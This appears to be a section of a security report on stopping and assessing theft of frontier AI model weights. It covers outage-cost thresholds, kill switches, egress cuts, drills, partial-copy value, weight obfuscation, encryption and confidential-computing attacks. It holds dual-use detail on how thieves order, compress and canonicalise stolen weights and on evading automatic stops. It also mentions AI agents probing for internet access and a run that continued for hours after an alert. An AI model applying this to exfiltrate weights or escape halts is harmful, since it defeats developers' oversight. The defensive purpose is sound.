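### Whether to wait

A 9 per cent chance of theft sounds like a reason to investigate first, but the right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *q* the chance that stopping now saves a model that would otherwise be lost, *V* the value of the model and *C* the cost of the outage. Stopping is worthwhile when

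*p × q × V > C*

RAND's figure of nearly $200 million for training Gemini Ultra can serve as a low value for *V*. If output tokens sell for $10 per million, the reference servers' 250 billion tokens a day bring in $2.5 million, so an hour's outage costs about $104,000. The thief may have finished already, or may be so far from finishing that a short wait does no harm, so *q* is set at only 10 per cent. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.09 × 0.1 × $200 million, or $1.8 million, about 17 times the cost of an hour's outage.

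For a company with 100 such data centres, stopping all of them costs about $10 million an hour. By the same calculation, this is worthwhile only if the probability of a theft that threatens them all is above 52 per cent. An alarm at one site is a good reason to stop that site, but not the other 99.

These prices and probabilities are illustrations, and they leave out some harms. Customers who rely on the service may leave after repeated outages, and a hospital or an emergency service may suffer harm that the lost revenue doesn't measure. The public would bear much of the damage if someone used a stolen model to build a weapon, so a developer that counts only its own losses will wait too long. An executive who has to choose in the middle of the night may also give most weight to the outage that customers will certainly notice, so it is better to settle the thresholds beforehand.

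### Graded responses and who may order them

The defender has options between doing nothing and shutting down the company. The table applies the same assumptions to four responses. The third column shows how likely a theft has to be for an hour of each response to pay for itself.

| Response | Cost per hour | Worth it above | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the site's egress cap | Up to $52,000 | 0.3%, if the extra time lets staff settle the matter | Automatic |
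| Isolate one server of 10,000 | $10 | 0.00005% | Automatic |
| Stop one data centre | $104,000 | 0.5% | Automatic on listed triggers, otherwise the security engineer on duty |
| Stop all 100 data centres | $10 million | 52% | A senior executive on call or a named deputy |

Halving the cap doubles the time needed to send out the compressed copy, from 90 minutes to three hours. This causes little disruption if other sites can serve the displaced users. But a thief who controls the servers can send stolen data ahead of users' answers, so throttling only gives defenders more time to make the next decision.

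Software can isolate a single server on weak evidence, because 100 false alarms a day would cost the developer only about $1,000 if each server stayed off for an hour. Isolating one server does nothing against a thief who controls all of them. If the software isolates dozens of servers in quick succession, that should count as an alarm for the whole site.

A data centre should have few automatic triggers, and they should be hard to set off by accident. One would be a network line full of traffic that doesn't match the logged answers. Another would be a read of a decoy weight file followed by a rise in outbound traffic. In every other case, the engineer on duty should be able to close the site without asking anyone. If a false alarm caused an hour-long outage once every 1,000 days, the cost would be about $38,000 a year.

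A more sensitive detector should trigger a milder first response. With one false alarm a month, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 0.3 per cent, which is barely enough to justify throttling and too low to justify closing the site. If the reviewer then finds the unmatched file read described above, that chance rises to about 12 per cent, which is enough to justify closing the site.

An intruder who learns what triggers an automatic stop can shut down the service at will. The intruder can also set off repeated false stops until tired staff disable the mechanism, and then begin the theft. The developer can reduce these risks by investigating every automatic stop as a possible attack and by requiring two people to disable the mechanism or reopen the line.

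NIST says that an organisation's leaders may hold the authority for high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services, and that the response policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Leaders can therefore delegate the decision in advance. They should do so for weights, because thieves working at the full rate can take another 21 GB in the half hour spent waking an executive and explaining the problem. If neither the executive nor the deputy answers within ten minutes, the engineer on duty should be able to stop every site. Where a cloud company runs the switches, the contract must specify who may order it to cut the line and how it will check that the caller is genuine.

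After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes stopping the default. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers the behaviour of models in OpenAI's research systems, but it would also suit weight theft, because uncertainty would lead to a stop instead of further discussion.

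OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If both steps took their full 30 minutes, a thief copying 1 TB a day would have two thirds of the compressed copy by the end of the hour. The company announced the rule on 18 August, a month before the research model reached the chatbot. If the September alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the staff took five times as long as the rule allows.

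### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out the order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can stop a research job from producing more model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the mechanism, a central service that keeps a register of research jobs.

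Each job gets an identification number and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with a central service whether the job may continue. Once a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software refuses all further requests from that job to any model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions in a cache to avoid asking the central service every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the central service fails, all requests fail too, so an intruder can't get around the stop by crashing the service.

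OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. Developers put egress caps in a separate device for a similar reason.

The 35-second figure covers only execution, starting when the system receives the order, so it excludes the two and a half hours that followed the September alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* presents the system as a response to that incident, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly say so.

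The system stops model output, not network traffic, which is the more important limit for weight theft. A thief who copies weight files from storage or a server's memory doesn't need the model to write anything. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running after its permission ends. If an AI agent had already started an ordinary file transfer, the agent would stop but the transfer could continue. The halt would help against an agent that needs to generate more output to find its next step, or a thief who hides weights in the model's answers.

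The system also covers only research. Raj reports that customer-facing servers are more centralised and already have separate tools for taking a model down, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to the inference servers in the reference case. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the halt or how many halts were caused by false alerts.

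### Closing the ways out

A developer needs a similar switch for the network, and the device that enforces the egress cap is the natural place for it. That device can cut the allowance to zero in well under a second. Under a cap of 1 TB a day, even a 35-second delay would let out only about 400 MB.

When responders block a line with a new firewall rule, they have to end the open connections too, because many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections and a transfer that has already started can continue. They then have to read the byte counter to confirm that the outflow has stopped. They also need to close the routes for backups, monitoring data and remote administration, and to stop anyone from removing disks. If the intruder has moved part of the copy to a storage account outside the protected site, the responders have to lock that account as well. They need a separate, well-protected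 connection for their own use, or they will lock themselves out.

Next, the responders isolate the affected machines without switching them off. Switching off a server erases its memory, including any programs, commands and encryption keys that the intruder kept only there. If the server is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can pause it and save the memory in a consistent state. The responders have to work quickly here too, because an intruder can write a program that erases itself when it loses its connection.

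Memory saved from an inference server can contain the model's weights, so investigators have another copy to guard and can't simply send it to an outside laboratory. Saving 1 TB of memory at 1 GB per second takes about 17 minutes. Saving that much from each of 10,000 servers would fill 10,000 TB, so the team has to pick a few machines and rely on logs for the rest. NIST advises recording each action the responders take and protecting the integrity of both that record and the evidence.

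Changing a stolen password may not end a session the intruder has already opened, so responders must cancel sessions too. Anthropic's hourly log-in rule for privileged cloud accounts limits a stolen session to an hour even if nobody notices it, but a thief copying at the full rate could take 42 GB in that time. Anthropic also refuses sensitive operations requested from outside approved networks, so a stolen credential will not work for them on the thief's own computer. An intruder on a machine inside an approved network could still use it.

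Responders should first secure the system that issues credentials, because an intruder who controls it can give himself new ones as fast as the team cancels the old. They should then secure the administrators' accounts, followed by the accounts that servers use. NIST gives rebuilding the main login system as an example of a procedure that an organisation should write down before an emergency. Cancelling access to the key service prevents more machines from decrypting the weight files but does not affect servers already running the model.

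### Second channels and early warnings to the intruder

A successful cut-off may close only the route that set off the alarm. NIST recommends checking other likely targets for signs of intrusion, because the attack may otherwise continue elsewhere unnoticed. In the reference case, the team should check the developer's other sites, the backups and any research cluster with a copy of the weights. A rise in outflow elsewhere soon after the first line closes would be a strong sign that the thief had a second route ready. Decoy files may also show where the intruder has been, and the record of removed drives may reveal a theft that didn't use the network.

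Closing the routes one at a time alerts the intruder. If the team cancels one account on Monday and isolates one server on Tuesday, he can install new back doors, delete logs or send the remaining data faster in the meantime. Responders who face a patient spy therefore often watch him until they have found all his ways in, then close them all at once. NIST describes the choice as a balance between recovering quickly and learning more about the attacker.

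The faster the weights are leaving, the less time the defender can spend watching the thief. A thief who hides 5 GB a day in the model's answers gets 8 per cent of the compressed copy during a day of observation, which may be acceptable if he has only just started. A thief taking 1 TB a day gets two thirds of it in an hour. The defender often doesn't know when the theft began, so even a slow thief may be close to finishing.

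When weights are leaving quickly, the team should close all the outgoing routes at the same time and investigate afterwards. This will alert the intruder but stop him from sending the rest of the copy. He can still damage systems and destroy evidence on the machines he controls. The team should also keep its plans off the company's ordinary email and chat, which he may be reading.

Defenders can sometimes stop the theft without making it obvious that they have done so. NIST mentions that some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can observe him. In a weight theft, the boundary device could accept and discard the stolen data while the server still receives the usual confirmations of delivery. A thief who checks the files at the other end will soon see that nothing is arriving, so this may gain only minutes or hours.

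A developer also needs to decide how long each emergency measure will last, as NIST suggests. NIST's examples range from a fix for a few hours to a permanent change. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused model output in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of job separately before letting it resume. Many jobs involving its strongest model were still on hold in mid-August. Reopening everything at once would let an intruder who was still inside use the same routes as before.

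### Drills

The developer can stage a test transfer and time the whole response to find out how long people take to follow the written plan and to catch faults that the plan doesn't reveal. OpenAI had a working monitor, a reviewer who responded within minutes and an automatic stop that it expected to fire, but the September run still continued for hours.

The planted file should contain random numbers and be as large as a copy of the weights worth stealing. A small control group sends it from an inference server to an address that the developer owns, without telling the staff on duty. The group records when the first byte leaves, when the alarm goes off, when a person opens the alarm, when someone gives an order and when the boundary counter shows no more of the file leaving. It also watches for a real theft during the drill, so that nobody dismisses one as part of the exercise.

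The pass mark should be based on how much data got out. A reasonable limit is a quarter of the smallest usable copy, or 15.6 GB for the 62.5 GB copy. This leaves a margin for better compression and for anything the thief took before the alarm.

| Rate of outflow | Time allowed from first byte to last |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second, no cap | 1.25 seconds |
| 1 TB a day | 22 minutes |
| 90 GB a day, with compressed answers | 4.2 hours |
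| 5 GB a day, hidden in answers | 3.1 days |

With a cap of 1 TB a day, the team might allow ten minutes for detection, five for triage, five for the decision and two for execution. If it can't meet those times, lowering the cap may be easier than speeding up the team.

Drills should include nights, weekends and the absence of the person who usually gives the order, and a developer should judge itself by its slowest responses. One delay of two and a half hours in 20 drills barely affects the median, but a thief needs only one such delay. Twenty passes in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a team that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of achieving them. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 consecutive passes, or more than a year of weekly drills.

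Some trials should test the equipment. The control group can switch off the service that authorises connections and check that the line closes, or order a stop while the servers are at their busiest. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. Such attempts can also serve as drills if someone times the response to any that succeed. Closing a whole data centre for ten minutes costs about $17,000 at the prices assumed above, so a developer can afford to do it a few times a year. The programme should also include legitimate but unusual transfers, because a team that shuts down the site at every alarm can pass every theft drill but will soon lose permission to shut it down.

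With one drill a week and the alarm rates in the Bayes example, about 99 per cent of alarms would come from drills. Staff would soon assume that every alarm was a drill, so the control group should tell them whether it was one only after they have finished responding.

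## Making a partial copy worth less

A thief who loses the connection halfway through a transfer keeps the weights already sent. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one but did not test this. Other researchers have come close to testing it by studying models with missing parts, because engineers delete parts of models to make them cheaper to run and lose parts when hardware fails.

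### Missing experts

Many of the largest models use the mixture-of-experts design. A layer often has 128 or 256 small networks, called experts, which hold most of the weights. A router picks about eight of them for each token.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, measured how well DeepSeek V3 performs when it loses experts and is not retrained. Losing one expert in 32 made almost no difference. With every second expert missing, the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 84.5 to 79.1 per cent. With the half that the test used most missing, it fell to 58.4 per cent, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 64.1 to 11.1. But a thief who can choose which experts to copy would take the most-used ones first.

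*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) tested such choices on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 36-billion-parameter model. Jha ran coding examples through the model, ranked the experts by how strongly they contributed, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of Python exercises.

| Experts kept | Share of all parameters | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
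| All | 100% | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Best half | 53% | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Best quarter | 30% | 78.7 | 65.9 |
| Best quarter, retrained | 30% | 84.1 | 68.5 |
| Random half | 53% | 31.1 | 27.8 |

For someone who wants only a programming assistant, a copy with the right half of this model's experts is worth nearly as much as the whole model. But that copy is much worse at other things. Its perplexity on general conversation more than doubled, and with only a quarter of the experts, perplexity rose sixfold.

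The retraining took under three hours on one desktop machine. It used the complete model's answers to fewer than 2,000 prompts, and a thief could collect those answers through an ordinary customer account.

Larger models may tolerate losing even more. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, removed three quarters of the experts from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and adjusted the remaining ones to compensate. The pruned model kept 97 per cent of the original's score on a mathematics test.

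The thief needs to know which experts to take. Jha's best ranking method for Qwen lowered a Gemma model's score by 16.5 points when only half the experts were kept, while a method based on how much traffic the router gives each expert left Gemma almost unharmed. Testing several rankings on the victim's servers would take computing time that a monitor might notice. Counting which experts ordinary users' requests activate would take much less computing time, and a thief who already controls an inference server could probably do it without being noticed.

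It is unclear why losing a random half of their experts ruined Jha's models when DeepSeek V3 survived the loss of every second expert. DeepSeek V3 is much larger, and most of its tests were multiple-choice, so errors could not build up over a long answer. A defender can't count on a thief's partial copy being as badly damaged as Jha's models were.

### Missing layers

A thief who sends the files in order and is stopped partway gets the early layers but none of the late ones, which does more damage to the copy. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then retrained them on answers from the complete versions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on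 tasks where it had to write out a solution. Removing even one layer could make a model fail at simple arithmetic or lose track of brackets in code.

Even after retraining on the same kind of problem as the test, the damaged Llama model scored 51.5 per cent on school mathematics, up from 0.9 per cent but below the original's 79.3. A separate model, which Nvidia made by removing half of Llama's layers and retraining on about 94 billion tokens, reached only half of the original's score.

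Shrestha and colleagues worked mostly with a single graphics processor and do not conclude that recovery is impossible. A state with a large cluster could use far more computing power. It would also start from something better than random numbers, which helps. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that attackers who had recovered the first layers of small image classifiers needed much less training data to build a model of nearly the same accuracy. But *Taylor Unswift* (2024) replaced about a billion of Mistral-7B's parameters with random values and could not relearn them from small sets of test questions. The results may differ simply because of the amount of data relative to the number of missing weights.

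Missing layers in the middle of a model are easier to replace. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied training runs that lose a block of consecutive layers when a machine fails. The researchers replaced the block with a weighted average of the blocks on either side and continued training. This method can't rebuild two neighbouring blocks if both are lost. The first and last blocks have only one neighbour each, so the researchers had to train those neighbours in advance to stand in for them. A thief who stopped halfway through the file would be missing a long run of layers, including the last, so averaging would not help.

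### The order in which the weights leave

These experiments measure parts of a model at close to full precision, but a competent thief would compress the weights before sending them. Jha found that rounding the weights of the whole model to about three bits did less harm and saved more space than deleting half the experts. Deleting experts became the better choice only below three bits. His smallest good version combined both methods, keeping half the experts at roughly four bits per weight. It took up 11.4 GB, compared with 72 GB for the original at 16 bits, and still solved 90.2 per cent of the HumanEval+ problems.

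A thief can also arrange the data so that he loses little if the transfer is interrupted. He could use Brown and colleagues' compression method to send a rough version of every layer first and the corrections afterwards. If the defender stopped the transfer halfway through, the thief would have a rough copy of the whole model instead of an accurate copy of half of it.

The number of bytes stolen is therefore a poor measure of what the thief has. Half of the 1 TB reference file is 500 GB, nearly seven times the 72 GB estimated earlier for the smallest usable copy. If deleting experts and extreme compression worked together as well as they do separately, a quarter of the experts might fit into about 22 GB. Nobody has tested that combination, but if it works, the 72 GB estimate is too high.

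A thief needs none of these tricks to steal an adapter. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a typical adapter size of 10 to 200 MB and the example of a team whose servers send out about 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could send out an adapter in 20 minutes to seven hours, while a 1 TB model would take almost four years. The adapter is useless without the model it modifies, but if that model is public, the thief can download it. The defender will rarely have time to interrupt such a theft, so it makes more sense to prevent access to the adapter than to make a partial copy less useful.

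### Weights that keep changing

A developer can try to ensure that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Buck Shlegeris proposed this in 2023 in a document on "gauge transformations", and Redwood Research included a version of it in its proposal for upload limits. The technique is a form of moving-target defence, which means changing a system regularly so that what an intruder has learned about it goes out of date.

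The method works because many different sets of weights make a model behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a model multiplies two of its weights and uses only the product. On Monday the server stores 6 and 4, and on Tuesday it stores 12 and 2. The product is 24 on both days, so users notice nothing. A thief who takes the first weight on Monday and the second on Tuesday has 6 and 2, so his copy calculates 12 instead of 24.

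In a real model the two numbers are large tables. An attention layer, which relates each token to the others, has a query matrix *Q* and a key matrix *K*, and its attention scores depend only on the product *QᵀK*. At the start of each period the server does the following:

1. It draws a random invertible matrix *O*.
2. It replaces *K* with *OK* and *Q* with *O⁻ᵀQ*, the version of *Q* that cancels the change.
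3. It wipes the old weights from the graphics processor's memory and loads the new ones.

The attention scores stay the same because *(O⁻ᵀQ)ᵀ(OK) = QᵀO⁻¹OK = QᵀK*. Redwood Research's version shuffles the order of a layer's neurons and of other internal parts, which is very fast.

If the defence worked perfectly, the thief would have to get a complete copy out within one period. Under a cap of 1 TB a day, at most 42 GB can leave in an hour, so changing the weights hourly would stop even a thief who used the entire allowance from sending the 72 GB copy. A thief hiding 5 GB a day in answers would get about 200 MB out in each one-hour period. However, changing *Q* and *K* does not change the layer's overall behaviour, so a complete layer stolen in one period would still work with layers stolen in others. Shuffling the internal dimensions that all the layers share would prevent this.

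The thief can counter this by converting each piece into a standard form before sending it. If the server has shuffled the neurons, he can sort them by the size of their weights, which shuffling doesn't alter. For rotated attention matrices, Brown and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components. Because *QᵀK* never changes, its components don't either, so he can use them as a fixed reference for pieces from every period.

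The reference alone doesn't restore working weights, because the converted matrices still depend on that period's *O*. To test how hard the last step is, Brown and colleagues put one converted layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the rotations connecting the two. The layer worked again after a few dozen training steps. Relearning every layer of the full model at once was much harder. Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief could instead repair the layers one at a time and move each back into the large model, but they tested only the repair step.

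One paper tested adding irregular noise to the weights and concludes that this defence is insufficient alone. The noise raised the error of the thief's conversion by nearly 50 per cent and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 per cent, but a sophisticated thief could filter it out. The thief does have to run the conversion on the victim's servers without being noticed, and that extra work may be the most the defender gains.

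Research on a related problem makes the defence look weaker still. Some companies that want to run private models on customers' devices disguise the weights with secret shuffles, scalings and masks, which they refresh regularly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that refreshing the disguise can help the attacker, because each refresh gives him another view of the same hidden weights. He lines up the columns of several views by testing which sets of columns depend on each other mathematically, then uses four aligned views to subtract the masks. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes a similar attack that undoes a shuffling scheme by aligning repeated observations until the weights can be calculated.

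These attackers see every disguised weight in every period, while a thief behind an egress cap can get only small pieces out. But a thief who controls the server also sees everything on it, and could match up the disguised weights from different periods before sending anything out.

### Weights that resist compression

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. Compression relies on patterns, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarity between the rows of each weight matrix. The model kept its performance on the training task, and its weights became 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

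For the reference model, that would increase the smallest usable copy from 72 GB to between 74 and 79 GB. A thief secretly sending out 5 GB a day would need about 15 or 16 days instead of 14 and a half. Lowering the egress cap by a tenth would add as much delay without changing the model. The result was also noisy, and it measured only the error in the restored weights, not how well the restored model answers questions.

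### Encrypting stored and moving copies

Encryption can do much more for copies that nobody is running, such as backups, files on disk and transfers between sites. Encrypted data looks random, so a thief without the key can't compress it or pick out the useful experts, and has to take the full 1 TB and then get the key.

With ordinary encryption, a thief who has the key and half of the file can read that half. In 1997 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest described an all-or-nothing transform, which makes an incomplete file unreadable. Before encrypting the file, the developer generates a random inner key and uses it to scramble every block. The developer then hashes all the scrambled blocks, combines the hash with the inner key, and appends the result as a final block. Anyone with the complete file can recalculate the hash, recover the inner key and unscramble the file. If even one block is missing,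 the hash comes out wrong and the inner key stays hidden.

A thief whose transfer stops at 99 per cent then cannot read any of what he has taken, even if he stole the outer key earlier. But the inner key is only a few bytes long. If he controls a machine that can read the whole file, he can calculate the inner key there and send it out, and every block he has already taken becomes readable. The transform also forces a server to read the whole file before using any of it, which takes about 17 minutes for 1 TB at 1 GB per second. Operators who load only part of the model onto each machine would have to transform each part separately.

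With a small key, a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only 32 more bytes to read it. A developer can make the key too big to smuggle out quickly. For example, the key could be a random 100 GB file, and the system could calculate a separate 32-byte working key for each part of the backup from scattered places in that file. A thief who can send out 5 GB a day would need 20 days to steal the whole file.

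This works only if the parts are tiny. If the developer divides the 1 TB backup into 1 MB parts, the million working keys total only 32 MB, and the thief can calculate them on the server and send them in about nine minutes. For the working keys to total 100 GB, each part would have to be only 320 bytes, which would make reading the backup very slow.

The developer can enlarge the encrypted file instead, by mixing in random padding before applying the all-or-nothing transform. At 100 GB a day, copying out a 10 TB version of the 1 TB model takes 100 days rather than ten. The larger file also needs ten times the storage and takes nearly three hours to load. Again, a thief who can decrypt the file on the victim's machines will discard the padding and send the compressed weights.

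A cheaper option is to keep the key in a hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device that stores the key and uses it on request without revealing it. If someone steals an encrypted backup, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies under a new key and destroy the old one, which makes the stolen file permanently useless. This works only if the thief hasn't already obtained the key or a decrypted working key. The module must also reject unusual requests, or a thief with a valid account can use it to decrypt the file.

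None of this protects the weights on an inference server, which has to decrypt them to run the model.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing extends encryption to data in use. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before the key service releases a key, the chip sends the service a signed statement identifying the software running inside, a step called attestation. If someone has altered the software, the service withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted.

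This protects mainly against cloud staff and intruders who control the host machine. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the inference software is inside the protected area and can read the weights.

Researchers have also broken the hardware protections. In October 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and British universities published Battering RAM, an attack that defeats the memory protection of Intel and AMD server chips with a $50 device fitted between the processor and its memory. The same month, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel and AMD chips use for attestation. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including in systems that use Nvidia's confidential graphics processors, and the key service will then send that machine the key to the weights. Both attacks require physical access to a machine,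 which a cloud technician may have and which the chip makers do not claim to protect against. StackWarp, published in January 2026, requires only control of the host's software to interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD chips. AMD has issued a fix for StackWarp.

Protected graphics processors are still uncommon outside data centres. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mature support for this protection is largely limited to Nvidia's recent server chips. Several research groups have therefore kept only the light calculations inside a protected area of the main processor and sent disguised weights to an ordinary graphics processor for the heavy ones.

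Researchers broke several versions of that compromise in 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a system that reused a fixed set of noise patterns to save time. The attacker learns the patterns, then works out the secret shuffles layer by layer to recover all the weights. Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme that adds multiples of one secret vector to every column of a weight matrix before shuffling the columns. Because every column uses the same vector, they could find it and subtract it. They matched at least 99.92 per cent of the shuffled columns to their original positions, and their rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of inputs. Zhou and colleagues broke ArrowCloak and several other schemes. They also proposed a stronger scheme but have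 tested it only against their own attack.

The attacks by Liu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues rely on the public model that the owner used to make the private one. Frontier developers don't publish such a model, so their weights would be harder to recover this way. A company that has fine-tuned an open model should assume that lightly disguising its weights won't protect them.

### Splitting a model across machines

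Operators already divide large models among many machines because a single machine can't hold them. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) calls spreading the experts over many devices the standard way to serve large mixture-of-experts models. If the reference model were divided evenly among 32 machines, each would hold about 31 GB.

If the weights are split across 32 machines, a thief on one machine gets only a thirty-second of the model. But the machines usually run the same software under the same administrators, so a flaw or password that gives access to one will often give access to all of them. Splitting slows a thief only if the parts have separate credentials, separate networks and preferably separate staff. It does not slow the total outflow, because a thief who controls all 32 machines can send a piece from each.

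The results on missing experts also show that a thief with the weights from 31 of 32 machines has a model almost as good as the original, and that one with the weights from 16 may have a fairly good one. Guarding one machine heavily therefore helps little if that machine holds only experts. It would help more if the machine held the parts that every token passes through, such as the attention layers, because losing whole layers does lasting damage. But operators copy those parts most. In *ReviveMoE*'s deployment, every group of machines that handles attention has its own copy of the attention weights. Operators also keep spare copies of the busiest experts, mainly to spread the work more evenly.

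### Replacing the model

If a theft takes long enough, the developer can replace the model before the thief finishes. Pieces of the old model don't fit the new one, and once the developer has deleted the old weights from every server and backup, the thief can't complete the copy.

The replacement has to come from a new training run. Developers often release an improved version made by training the same weights further, which changes them only slightly. The change can be so slight that Liu and colleagues matched the columns of a fine-tuned model to those of the public original even after the fine-tuned model's columns had been disguised. A thief could combine pieces of the old weights with pieces of the updated ones and repair the differences with some training.

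New training runs are expensive and infrequent. If a developer replaces its main model once a year, replacement defeats only thieves who copy less than about 200 MB a day, since anyone faster will have the 72 GB copy within the year. The developer would train the new model anyway, so the added burden is mainly moving customers off the old one promptly. Many companies keep old models available for years because customers depend on them, which gives a patient thief more time to finish copying them.

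### Comparing the measures

Encryption with keys kept in separate hardware is the best first step because it is inexpensive, well established, and protects the forgotten backups that thieves look for. Confidential computing comes next, since it is the only measure here that protects weights in use from the machine's administrators. Moving-target weights and resistance to compression need more research before they are deployed.

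| Measure | Main cost | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-target weights | Regular reloading of every server | Running models, against piecemeal theft | The thief converts pieces to a standard form |
| Training against compression | Extra training | Slightly lengthens any compressed theft | The gain is only 3 to 10% |
| All-or-nothing transform | Slower loading, no partial reads | Backups and transfers that the thief copies incompletely | The thief calculates the short inner key on a machine that can read the whole file |
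| Enlarged keys or files | Storage and loading time | Encrypted backups | The thief sends working keys or decrypted weights instead |
| Keys in separate hardware | Special devices, dependence on the key service | Every encrypted copy | The thief gets a key before the developer destroys it, or reads a running server |
| Confidential computing | Recent chips, some loss of speed | Running models, against host administrators | Physical attacks, chip flaws, or a flaw in the protected software |
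| Splitting across machines | Separate staff and credentials | The parts on machines the thief hasn't reached | One flaw opens every machine, or the missing part doesn't matter |
| Replacing the model | A new training run, customers who must move | Models under very slow theft | The thief finishes first, or the new weights resemble the old |

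## After the cut-off: measuring the loss, tracing copies and reporting

Once responders have cut the connection, the developer has to work out whether the thief has a usable model. Investigators can't look at the thief's disk, so they calculate the most data that could have left the network and plan for that amount.

### Putting an upper limit on the loss

The egress cap gives the quickest upper limit on how much data was stolen through the line. If the thief had access to the reference servers for six hours under a cap of 1 TB a day, at most 250 GB can have left that way.

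The stolen 250 GB is a quarter of the 16-bit file, but it may still be the whole model. At four bits per parameter, the reference model takes up 250 GB. If the thief compressed the weights by a factor of 16, as Brown and colleagues report doing with a small model, a complete copy takes up 62.5 GB, so 250 GB could hold four. A developer that announced the theft of "a quarter of the file" could badly mislead the public.

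If the cap lets unused allowance build up, the limit is higher. In the earlier example, the allowance refilled at 1.1 TB a day and up to 150 GB could build up. Over six hours that permits 425 GB, but a line limited to 1.5 TB a day could carry only 375 GB, so investigators can use the smaller figure.

Better records can bring the limit down a long way. The table uses invented readings for the same six hours.

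| Evidence | What it shows | Most the thief can have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Egress cap | 1 TB a day for six hours | 250 GB |
| Byte counter at the boundary | 240 GB left in total | 240 GB |
| Log of answers | Answers and packet headers account for 228 GB | 12 GB, plus data hidden in answers |
| Re-run of stored answers | At most about 1.3 GB hidden in answers | About 13 GB |

For the last row, the team re-runs 10,000 randomly chosen answers from the roughly 125 million that the reference servers send in six hours. If it finds no crudely altered answers, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 10,000 were altered this way. That is at most 37,500 answers, which could carry about 38 MB at 1 KB each. A more careful thief could have used near-ties between tokens to hide data in every answer, which would come to 1.25 GB by the 0.5 per cent estimate of Rinberg and colleagues. The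 rows total about 13 GB, roughly a fifth of the 62.5 GB copy.

Flow records show where the unexplained 12 GB went. If it all went to one address, even records from a router that samples one packet in 1,000 would be enough to estimate the amount sent there to within about 2 per cent.

The amount of the weight file that the thief read limits the share of the model he can have, regardless of how many bytes he sent out. If he could reach the weights only through the storage system and read 300 GB of the 1 TB file, he has at most 30 per cent of the model, however well he compressed it. This limit doesn't apply if he also controlled an inference server, because its memory holds all the weights.

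All these calculations depend on when the theft began, which is often the least certain figure. Investigators should count from when the intruder could first have reached the weights, because the transfer that set off the alarm may not have been the first. With a cap of 1 TB a day, each extra day adds 1 TB to the maximum possible loss. An intruder with two weeks of access, as the contractors had to Anthropic's models, could have taken up to 14 TB.

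The team also has to set an upper limit on how much could have left by every other route, including the developer's other sites, its backups and its disks. The byte count at the boundary is irrelevant if a technician walked out with an unencrypted drive holding the full file.

### When to assume a total loss

The developer should compare the upper limit, rather than its best guess, with the smallest copy worth having. That size is uncertain because the 62.5 GB figure comes from a small model, and deleting experts as well might shrink a copy to 22 GB, the untested estimate given earlier. In the example, 13 GB is below both figures and 250 GB is far above both.

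Some findings justify assuming a total loss whatever the byte count:

- The boundary counter or the log of answers has a gap long enough for a complete copy to leave, which is 90 minutes at the full rate.
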